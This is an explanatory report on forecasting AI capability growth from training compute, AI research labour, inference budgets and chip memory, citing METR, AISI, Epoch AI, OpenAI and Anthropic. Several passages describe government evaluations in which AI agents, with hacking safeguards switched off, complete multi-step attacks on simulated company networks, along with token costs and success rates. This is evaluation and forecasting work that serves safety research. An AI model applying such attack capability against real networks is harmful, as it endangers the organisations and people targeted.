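The second delay is longer because the later a milestone falls after a slowdown begins, the more it slips. If compute growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due in early 2029 slips by one year, to 2030, and one due in early 2032 slips by four years, to 2036. The 80 percent horizon is shorter than the 50 percent horizon, so more of its growth to a given task length falls in the slow period.

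This also makes the 2033 date fragile. If METR's trend since 2023 continues, models reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent in September 2027, before the projected slowdown, so the slowdown would not delay that milestone. However, the results for Llama and Qwen still curve slightly after the correction. When the researchers let the elasticity fall as compute grows, the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. Long delays to distant milestones are therefore more believable than the specific dates attached to them.

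### Whether research is short of compute or of labour

The model leaves out researchers' labour, some of which AI can increasingly do. If labour also limits progress, AI agents could keep algorithms improving even as compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues assume there will be no software-only singularity, the extreme case in which better AI keeps speeding up the research that produces it without any more chips.

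In an appendix they replace E with E^(1−α) · L^α, where L is research labour and α is its weight. With α ≈ 0.67, again an estimate for OpenAI, the growth rate of the horizon becomes

g_Y ≈ 0.454 · (1.31 · g + 0.64 · g_L)

OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. At that rate labour makes little difference, and halving compute growth lowers the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. But the number of agents can grow much faster than staff. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year, or double every four to five months, to keep the horizon growing at its old rate.

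The same numbers can be used to check for runaway feedback. Suppose compute is fixed and every doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles the amount of AI labour. Each 1 percent gain in efficiency then leads to a further 0.64 percent, which leads to about 0.41 percent, and so on until the gains fade. The feedback would sustain itself if the further gain were above 1 percent. That remains possible, because 0.64 is the product of two rough estimates.

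It is also unclear whether labour can replace compute this smoothly. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this using data on four laboratories between 2014 and 2024. They found that the two inputs could replace each other in one version of their analysis, but not in another that allowed for experiments having to grow along with the largest models.

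#### Anthropic

Much more direct evidence came in 2026 from METR, which spent eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its staff. The blogger thezvi quotes the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the speed-up was 1.9-fold, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

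METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI use, with a lot of uncertainty. In the compute-only model, the pace of progress cannot double while compute growth stays the same, so the model's assumption looks wrong for Anthropic. If horizon growth speeds up as much as the index did, and the speed-up continues when compute growth slows, halving compute growth would bring Anthropic roughly back to its old trend. The one-month horizon would then arrive nearer 2029 than 2033. If the speed-up were only 1.3 times, halving compute growth would leave progress at about two-thirds of the old pace.

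This result warrants caution because the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. The acceleration also depends on models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October and remained unreleased. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration could show others how to go faster.

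Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures in informal polls, where users of its strongest internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports more on the inputs to research than on its pace. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, total labour would be 4.1 times human labour alone. In the formula above, that gives a one-time lengthening of the horizon by a factor of only 1.5, and labour has to keep multiplying to keep raising the growth rate.

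Before June, agents had worked less in total than people, so on this generous count total labour more than doubled in about two and a half months over the summer. If that growth continues, and if the agents' work is as useful as the researchers', it is well above the rate needed to offset a halving of compute growth. The second condition is doubtful. Agents' success rates generally rose across several levels of difficulty between January and July, but more than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

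OpenAI also says that compute limits its progress and may do so more as other obstacles shrink. In August, when new security rules restricted work on its Astra models, the chips given to those models in the training workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59 percent in a week. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips. OpenAI's data support forecasting a faster rate while agents and compute both multiply, but give little reason to expect that rate to continue if compute stops growing.

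#### Smaller studies, and how to weigh them

Smaller studies address how much research speeds up when AI writes much more of the code. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies more than twice the output per researcher, if the code is of equal quality. Others at METR disagree. In a survey published in May, METR tried to separate speed from value, because AI can increase people's speed more than the value of their work. For instance, people may take on extra tasks that are worth doing only because AI does them quickly.

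Controlled experiments would be better evidence, but they are getting harder to run. In February, METR reported that its newest productivity study had become unreliable because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those developers are probably the ones AI helps most, so the study would understate AI's effect on productivity.

Agents working alone have achieved less. In July, METR set six agents to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. It compared their progress with the cost of human work, about $2,500 per 1 percent improvement. The best agents beat people on budgets of up to roughly $3,000, but beyond that people were the better investment. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its setup was wasteful, but the share spent on experiments still shows how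 quickly the cost of compute can limit the gains from cheap labour.

The evidence suggests that labour contributes something. But compute was also growing quickly at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the evidence doesn't show that compute no longer matters. A slowdown forecast is about a leading laboratory with plenty of AI labour and no new chips, which nobody has yet observed. A reasonable forecast would keep the link between compute and task length but treat the published delays as the long end of the range.

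### Criticisms of extending the line

METR has few tasks that still challenge the best models. Its January set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. For one model, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13, or about sixteen months of progress at the rate since 2023. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

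METR replies that these intervals allow for a completely new set of tasks, whereas successive models attempt mostly the same ones. A set that overstates one model's time horizon will tend to overstate the next model's too, so the slope is more certain than the level. This is partly right, but changing the tasks in January also changed the slope. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mostly because the estimates for older models went down and those for newer models went up. Scoring partial success, as in METR's July experiment, would get more information from each run and require testers to state how much an agent may spend, which the time horizon leaves partly unspecified.

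A second criticism is that the tasks are too tidy. Each is self-contained and has a clear measure of success, while real work depends on colleagues, unwritten knowledge and a familiar body of code. METR agrees, and compares a two-hour task to two hours' work for a new employee, who knows far less about the project than an experienced one. Its follow-up work found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass the tests on SWE-bench Verified.

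The growth rate may carry over to untidy work even if the level does not. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, at very different levels. If an agent's horizon on untidy work is a tenth of the measured one, that work is about 3.3 doublings behind, or fourteen months at the rate since 2023. If compute growth halved, the same gap would take more than two years to close in the compute-only model. This gap therefore matters more than the fit of the trend line for forecasting when agents could run a long criminal operation.

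Published trends can also lag behind what companies have. Anthropic was using its newest models internally for research while the public charts stopped at older ones, and METR does not measure every public model either. This lag makes outsiders forecast dates that are too late. The human interventions in OpenAI's data push the forecast dates too early, because a success with help is weaker evidence of what the agent could do on its own.

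Extending any trend line also assumes that whatever drove past growth will continue. METR justifies its exponential by saying that linear and hyperbolic curves fit its data up to March 2025 much worse, and that it had seen no sign of levelling off. But the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, so a good fit to past data is only weak evidence against a later slowdown. METR acknowledges that small differences in such early data can lead to wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

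The compute model was meant to replace this kind of extrapolation with a causal explanation, but it has the poorest data. Few sources record both compute and capability. Epoch AI's September table of ECI scores gives a date and an interval for nearly every model but no training compute, which the leading developers seldom publish. Whitfill and colleagues had to merge METR's horizons with separate compute figures, some of them estimates. The hypothetical developer knows how much compute each of its own runs used. It could train several sizes of model with its current methods, measure their horizons, and estimate its own elasticity instead of relying on 0.454, a figure from two families of open models that predate the spread of reasoning training.

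## Inference compute: what a finished model gains from a larger budget

Training fixes a model's parameters, but what it can do still depends on how much compute someone spends running it. An agent that fails a task with a million tokens may complete it with fifty million. Benchmark scores and time horizons therefore depend partly on the compute budget, which testers often keep small to save money.

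A user can use more compute on a task in three ways. The model can work for longer, writing out more reasoning, trying things with its tools and correcting its mistakes. The user can run the same task many times and keep the best result, which researchers call repeated sampling. Or the user can run many agents that divide up the problem and share their results.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

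1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1 percent, ten attempts give about a 1 percent chance of at least one success, a hundred give 9.5 percent and a thousand give 63 percent. A success takes 1/p attempts on average, so at a dollar per attempt each success costs about $1,000.

Making many attempts only helps a user who can recognise a successful one. An intruder knows when a break-in has worked, and a computer can check a formal proof. But suppose the user relies on a checker that wrongly approves 1 percent of bad answers. If a thousand attempts include one right answer, the checker will approve it along with about ten wrong ones, and a user who picks one of the eleven will probably pick a wrong one.

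The attempts also have to fail independently. An average success rate of 0.1 percent could mean that the model has a 10 percent chance on one task in a hundred and no chance on the rest. A thousand attempts at every task would then solve 1 percent of the tasks, not 63 percent.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, runs a test called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose parameters anyone can download. One Opus run therefore costs as much as about 71 DeepSeek runs. But DeepSeek's runs stalled earlier in the attack on average, and if all 71 got stuck at the same step, they would get no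 further than a single run.

### Longer runs

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that each doubling of the token budget raised agents' success rate on hacking exercises by about the same number of percentage points. The agents solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models from before November 2025 gained less from the larger budgets.

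A larger budget also lengthens the time horizon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the best models' 80 percent horizon on hacking tasks at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The longest task in this set takes an expert 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure goes slightly beyond the data. AISI also looked at the cheapest successful run on each task and found that the tokens an agent needs grow as a power of the time a human needs, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1. A task twice as long therefore needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, and a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

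The newest results come from Zero Energy, a better-defended simulated network in which AISI planted no way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two models solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved it in none. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A limit of 50 million tokens would have stopped at least half of its runs before they succeeded. Even the fastest run cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, so a limit of 2.5 million tokens, worth about $6 at the median run's price per token, would probably have stopped them all. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, the network had no human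 defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended.

The hypothetical developer can use these figures to estimate the gain from ten times the inference compute per task. Between 2.5 and 50 million tokens, 20 times the budget made the horizon 7 times as long, an exponent of about 0.65. If the same relation holds, ten times the tokens would make the horizon 4.5 times as long. That is more than the 2.8-fold gain estimated earlier for ten times the training compute, although the two figures come from different tasks and reliability levels. The developer would also pay for the extra tokens on every task. As GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out, a model that needs more compute per copy can run in fewer copies at once, and chip memory may limit the number further.

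### Where the gains level off

Outside hacking, the results vary a lot. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with much larger budgets than usual. The models could submit any number of answers, and the researchers credited the best one. They also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten solved it. The table shows average gains across models, in percentage points except for HealthBench, which has its own scale.

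| Benchmark | Tokens per run: usual → enlarged | Gain | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1M → 10M | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 → 5M | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M → 10M | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16M → 30M | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
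| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 → 10M | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model's score levelled off within 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

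HealthBench also shows the largest gain from splitting the budget into ten runs, but a patient might not benefit, because the researchers used doctors' scoring criteria to pick the best answer, and models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Feedback made a large difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where further answers raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they did not.

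Newer models generally gain less from splitting the budget into several short runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, although the test had only twelve problems. These models seem to make better use of a long run, so they lose more when it is cut short.

METR's July experiment used a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, to test how well agents could speed up the training of a small language model. METR calls the largest budget at which an agent achieves at least as much improvement as people would for the same money its expenditure horizon. Human progress rises in proportion to spending, at the $2,500 per 1 percent given earlier, whereas the agents found some easy improvements cheaply and then slowed down. The expenditure horizon was $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus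 4.1 made no real progress.

These dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost for people to achieve a 1 percent gain. At $1,000, the horizons would be $120 for Opus 4.8 and $160 for GPT-5.5, which reverses their order. At $10,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $14,400. Agents also keep improving beyond their horizons. The newest models kept finding small gains at budgets well into the thousands of dollars, although the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about half to 60 percent of the total speed-up.

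### Thousands of agents on one problem

The most extreme public example of inference compute use is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In September 2026, about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model found a solution in 88 hours. OpenAI had asked some groups of agents to prove that the equations can break down and others to prove that they can't. If all the agents ran the whole time, their combined running time was about 100 years.

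The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens while solving this problem, an average of 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent, according to OpenAI's account as quoted by the blogger Simon Willison. At the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which Willison uses for a similar estimate, the tokens would cost about $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

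It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the number of agents. OpenAI described the model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and has published no comparable attempt with a hundred or a thousand agents. Nearly 100 agents needed about 50 hours for a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. That is less than 1 percent of the agent-hours used by the 10,000 agents, but the problems differ, so the two results don't show how success grows with the number of agents. The formula for repeated sampling doesn't apply to the 10,000 agents because it assumes independent attempts, and they could build on one another's work.

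### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

A developer can often reach the same score with a smaller training run and more inference. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares published results on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The best models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70 percent, while those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that offsetting a tenfold reduction in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude), but these token counts differ by only a factor of 14. Both figures fall within the range of one to two orders of magnitude that Ruiloba Portilla cites from Epoch AI's earlier *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*.

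Inference compute depends on model size as well as the number of tokens. A model trained with a tenth of the compute usually has fewer parameters, so it needs less arithmetic per token. If the larger model has 2.8 times as many parameters, as the Chinchilla law suggests, the smaller one can generate 14 times as many tokens with only about 5 times the inference compute.

Which option is cheaper depends on how much people will use the model, because a developer pays for training once and for inference on every task. Let T be the training compute of the larger model, i its inference compute per task and n the number of tasks. The two options cost the same when

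T + n·i = T/10 + 5·n·i

which gives n = 0.225 · T/i. If one task takes a millionth of the larger model's training compute, the smaller model is cheaper for up to about 225,000 tasks. A company with millions of users would choose the larger training run. Someone with a single valuable target would do better with the smaller model and a lot of inference, and a rule that counts only training compute would not register the difference.

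Extra inference compute can replace training compute only within limits. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens in every period examined, and that models with more training compute scored higher at any given inference budget. The gains also depend on the task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token, while on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the smaller one gained more. The larger models tended to gain more per token than the smaller ones on harder benchmarks, so on the tasks that matter most for safety, extra inference may be a poor substitute for training.

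The comparison covers models from different developers and years, so some of the apparent effect of training compute may come from better methods. Training can also make inference more useful, because a model that has learned to check its work gains more from a long inference run than one that repeats its mistakes. A developer may therefore get the most from increasing both training and inference compute.

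### What a test at one budget shows

A model's capability is better described as a curve, S(B), which gives its success rate S at each budget B. Which of two models has the higher success rate can depend on the budget. In METR's data, o1 did better than the later models o3 and GPT-5 at small token budgets and worse at large ones. The speed of progress also depends on the budget. For models released in the year before AISI's analysis, the time horizon on hacking tasks grew about 60 percent faster with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

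If a model succeeds at a task within a small budget, a user with a hundred times the budget can expect at least the same success, but a failure shows much less about what that user could achieve. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.1 percent per attempt. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 99 percent chance of seeing them all fail. A user with a hundred times the budget can make a thousand attempts and, if the attempts are independent, has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. The tester's result would be accurate, but ten attempts are too few to distinguish a 0.1 percent chance of success from zero.

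A forecaster can try to extend the curve to longer runs. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, the model would reach about 41 percent after 6.6 doublings, to 200 million tokens. But the curve could flatten just beyond the largest budget tested. GLM-5.2, for example, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first eleven steps of The Last Ones and then stalled.

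Testing at several budgets reduces this uncertainty. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget, the score is only a lower bound. If it stayed flat over the last tenfold increase, spending more on the same tools, used in the same way, would probably gain little, though better tools or a human helper could still raise the success rate. AISI is also trying to predict results at high budgets from cheaper runs. Its runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each in March, but a full evaluation needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

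Repeated attempts against a real target are less likely to succeed than this calculation implies, because a failed attack may alert the defenders and lower the chance of success for every later attempt. Someone searching for a flaw in a copy of the software on their own machine can fail a thousand times without alerting the defenders.

### Whether recent progress came from higher spending

If models improve mainly because users spend more per task, progress should slow once an agent costs as much as the person it replaces. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, published in October 2025, Toby Ord argued that most of the gain from reasoning training comes from longer reasoning, which raises the cost of each task. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was probably its starting point. He plotted the reasoning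 model's score against the number of tokens it used and extended the line back to the number the older model used. He attributed any advantage the newer model still had at that point to training, and the rest of its gain to longer reasoning.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
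| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

These figures cover one pair of models from one developer. The split also understates training's contribution because, as Ord notes, training taught the model to use reasoning up to 30 times as long. The older model might have gained little from the same number of tokens.

In December 2025, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* used a METR chart to estimate agents' hourly costs, dividing the cost of a task by the hours a human would need for it. At their cheapest, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 per human hour, compared with $120 for a software engineer. They cost far more near the longest tasks they could manage. GPT-5's cost rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3's reached $350 on tasks of an hour and a half. Models with longer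 time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord concluded that part of METR's trend came from unsustainable spending, but warned that the chart covered few models and that the prices for OpenAI's models might be several times too high.

In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt replied that a rising cost per task may only mean that agents are doing larger tasks, since a two-day job costs more than a one-day job whoever does it. Greenblatt would attribute progress to inference scaling only if the cost rises as a share of what a human would charge. If an agent's cost goes from $10 on a $100 job to $100 on a $1,000 job, it is still a tenth of the human cost, and the same kind of progress can continue. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came without a rise in that share, with some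 exceptions, such as gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The post's charts use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but are not evidence for this view of 2025.

Greenblatt's distinction weakens arguments based only on agents using more tokens per task. It does not undercut Ord's December figures, which are costs per human hour and so already account for task size. The two writers largely agree on what to measure, and newer data mostly support Greenblatt. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the 80 percent horizon on hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 with the limit fixed at 2.5 million tokens, so the trend did not depend on larger budgets. Larger budgets were also cheap. At AISI's price for Claude Opus 4.6, 50 million tokens cost about $43, or $3 per human hour on a 14-hour task. A newer model's price per token could be nearly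 40 times as high before the model cost as much as the engineer in Ord's comparison.

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more reliably. They also needed fewer tokens per solved task on four of six benchmarks. On Zero Energy, the median cost fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. This evidence comes mostly from hacking, software and mathematics, where agents can check their work. In fields where they can't, an expert may have to review every attempt, and any comparison with human labour should include the cost of that review.

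## Memory: what a model can hold, and how fast it can read it

Extra inference compute only helps if the chips can read the data they need from memory fast enough. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters, which fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. It needs about two operations per parameter to generate a token, or 140 billion operations. Srivastava, Modi and colleagues at the cloud provider DigitalOcean point out that a chip also has to load every parameter and the whole key-value cache from memory for each new token. Eight H100 chips working together can do the arithmetic in less than 0.02 milliseconds, but they take about 5 milliseconds to read the parameters, roughly 300 times as long.

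Operators reduce this problem by serving many users at once. The chips read the parameters once and use them for the next token in every conversation, so with about 300 conversations the arithmetic would take as long as the reading. Pretraining has the same advantage, because the model processes huge numbers of tokens together. When serving users, though, the chips must store and read a separate cache for each conversation.

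### The size of the key-value cache

A language model processes text in a series of layers. In each layer, several attention heads pick out relevant information from earlier tokens. For every token, the cache holds a key, which determines how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which is the information they take from it. The size of the cache in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

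The 2 at the start accounts for the key and the value. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, and uses two bytes per number. That gives 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes per token. A conversation of 131,072 tokens, the model's maximum, needs 43 gigabytes.

Three hundred conversations of that length would need almost 13,000 gigabytes of memory, and eight H100s hold 640. The parameters take up 140 gigabytes of that, which leaves room for 11 conversations. With 11 conversations, the chips would use only about 3 percent of their arithmetic capacity, even if they read their memory at the full listed speed.

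Better designs can shrink the cache, much as better algorithms reduce the compute a model needs. Llama's 64 attention heads share 8 sets of keys and values. If each head had its own set, the same conversation would take 344 gigabytes instead of 43. Storing each number in one byte instead of two would halve the 43 gigabytes but might reduce accuracy. A forecast of how many agents a given amount of memory can support therefore goes out of date when cache designs improve.

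### What four times the memory buys

Suppose the hypothetical developer runs this model on eight-chip machines, and each machine's memory grows from 640 to 2,560 gigabytes. The parameters still take 140 gigabytes, so the room for caches grows from 500 to 2,420 gigabytes, almost fivefold. Each machine can now hold 56 agents with full contexts instead of 11, or it can keep 11 agents and give each a context of about 670,000 tokens, if the model is trained to handle texts that long. With a model that has 2.8 times the parameters, each machine could still hold 50 agents, or somewhat fewer if the larger model needs more cache per token.

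*DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, shows a similar effect on real hardware. NVIDIA's B300 has 50 percent more memory than its B200, but with 384 agent sessions running at once, it kept nearly twice as many tokens in its working cache (43 million, compared with 22 million). This may be because the model's parameters take up the same amount of memory on either system, which leaves all the extra memory free for the cache. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 800 gigabytes at half a byte each. That leaves about 740 gigabytes on eight B200s, which have 192 gigabytes each, and about 1,500 on eight B300s, which have 288 each.

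Agents need this memory even while idle. An agent may wait minutes for a program to finish, and if the operator deletes its cache during that time, the model has to process the whole text again. For 131,072 tokens, that takes at least 1.8 × 10^16 operations. Operators can instead move waiting caches to ordinary computer memory or disks, which are cheaper but slower, and SemiAnalysis finds that long agent sessions make this necessary. Moving the caches saves time only if the transfer is efficient.

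### The supply of memory

Like Micron's estimate, an analysis reposted by the electronics supplier ALLPCB suggests that memory improves more slowly than arithmetic. It found that capacity and bandwidth per chip doubled about every four years, while arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows about 3.4-fold each time bandwidth doubles. The industry can make up for this by buying more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total bandwidth of the AI chips shipped has grown 4.1-fold a year.

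Memory is also the largest part of a chip's cost. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory rose from 52 percent of component spending on AI chips in early 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025. The dies that do the arithmetic stayed at 13 to 14 percent. Digital Today, a Korean news site, gives Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the 63 percent figure as 60 to 67 percent, or 54 to 73 percent under wider assumptions.

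Four chip designers, NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, according to Epoch AI. They can't gain much more by outbidding other buyers, so further growth depends on factories making more. Memory makers have been switching production from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) attributes most of an estimated 50 percent rise in the price of ordinary memory in late 2025 to this switch. The price rise also makes it more expensive to store waiting caches outside the chips.

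### Counting agents instead of operations

The 4.6-fold yearly growth in capacity for running agents, mentioned earlier, comes from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, which Epoch AI published in November 2026. The figure covers all AI chips sold. Their peak 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of arithmetic came with almost 1.8 times as much capacity for agents as a year earlier.

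The estimate uses an index from Li (2026), *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, that combines arithmetic speed, memory and communication between chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a workload in which each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and the model processes about 1,000 new ones. On this workload, one GB300, a recent NVIDIA chip, can do as much work as eight H200s. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, makes up 50 percent of the world's peak arithmetic but 73 percent of its capacity for agents.

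The 90 percent interval for the growth, 4.2- to 5.1-fold, accounts for uncertainty about chip sales and types of hardware, but not about how well the software runs. When Epoch AI checked the index against a GB300 running a real model, Kimi K3, the chip reached about half the predicted throughput. The growth estimate is still right if older chips fall short by the same fraction, but if software for the newer chips is less mature, real capacity has grown less than 4.6-fold.

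Epoch AI also expects growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, but the step from the GB300 to NVIDIA's next platform should raise capacity per chip only about 2.2-fold, compared with eightfold for the previous step.

Other definitions of capacity give very different ratios. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many a system can serve while each still gets its answers fast enough. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* relays NVIDIA's results on this test: 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a ratio of 41, compared with eight on Epoch AI's index. The minimum speed probably widens the gap, because a chip that narrowly misses it has to serve fewer agents to reach it. Forecasters who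 give a number of agents should therefore also state each agent's context length and minimum speed.

The number of agents that can run at once depends heavily on the length of their context. Epoch AI counted 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips at the end of 2025, which together provided about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. At 192 gigabytes per GB200 and 288 per GB300, they had almost 800 million gigabytes of memory. If each agent needs 43 gigabytes, that is enough for about 19 million agents at once, even with no memory set aside for parameters. Epoch AI's upper estimate is that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models, which would also need much smaller caches.

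### What a forecast in FLOP misses

FLOP is still a good measure for pretraining, where chips can use each parameter many times after reading it. It is less reliable for reinforcement learning, because the model must generate many attempts to learn from, and memory often limits generation. FLOP is least reliable for predicting how many agents a developer can run. Over the past year, a forecaster who assumed that the number of agents grows in line with arithmetic would have underestimated its growth. The same forecaster would overestimate growth for the hypothetical developer, which has ten times the arithmetic but can hold only about five times as many long-context agents. This smaller increase also limits the developer's exposure to the risks of running many agents at once.

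A fixed conversion rate between memory and arithmetic can't correct this, because *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that the arithmetic agents need per unit of bandwidth or capacity varies substantially with the task and the model's design. Chip designers also make different choices. OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, has less memory than the GB300 but reads it considerably faster, at 15.4 terabytes a second. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* reports that in OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño processed 1.5 to 1.9 times as much per kilowatt as NVIDIA's systems, though each GB300 processed 20 to 25 percent more than each Jalapeño. The tests used prompts of about 8,000 tokens, each of which would take less than 3 gigabytes with Llama's cache, so they are weak evidence about which chip is better for agents with long histories.

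### Whether more context makes a model more capable

So far, extra memory has meant more agents or longer texts, but it might also make each agent better at its work. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, predict scores from training compute and context together:

score = (1 − e^(−A·(C/C₀)^α)) · (1 − e^(−B·(n/n₀)^β)) · w

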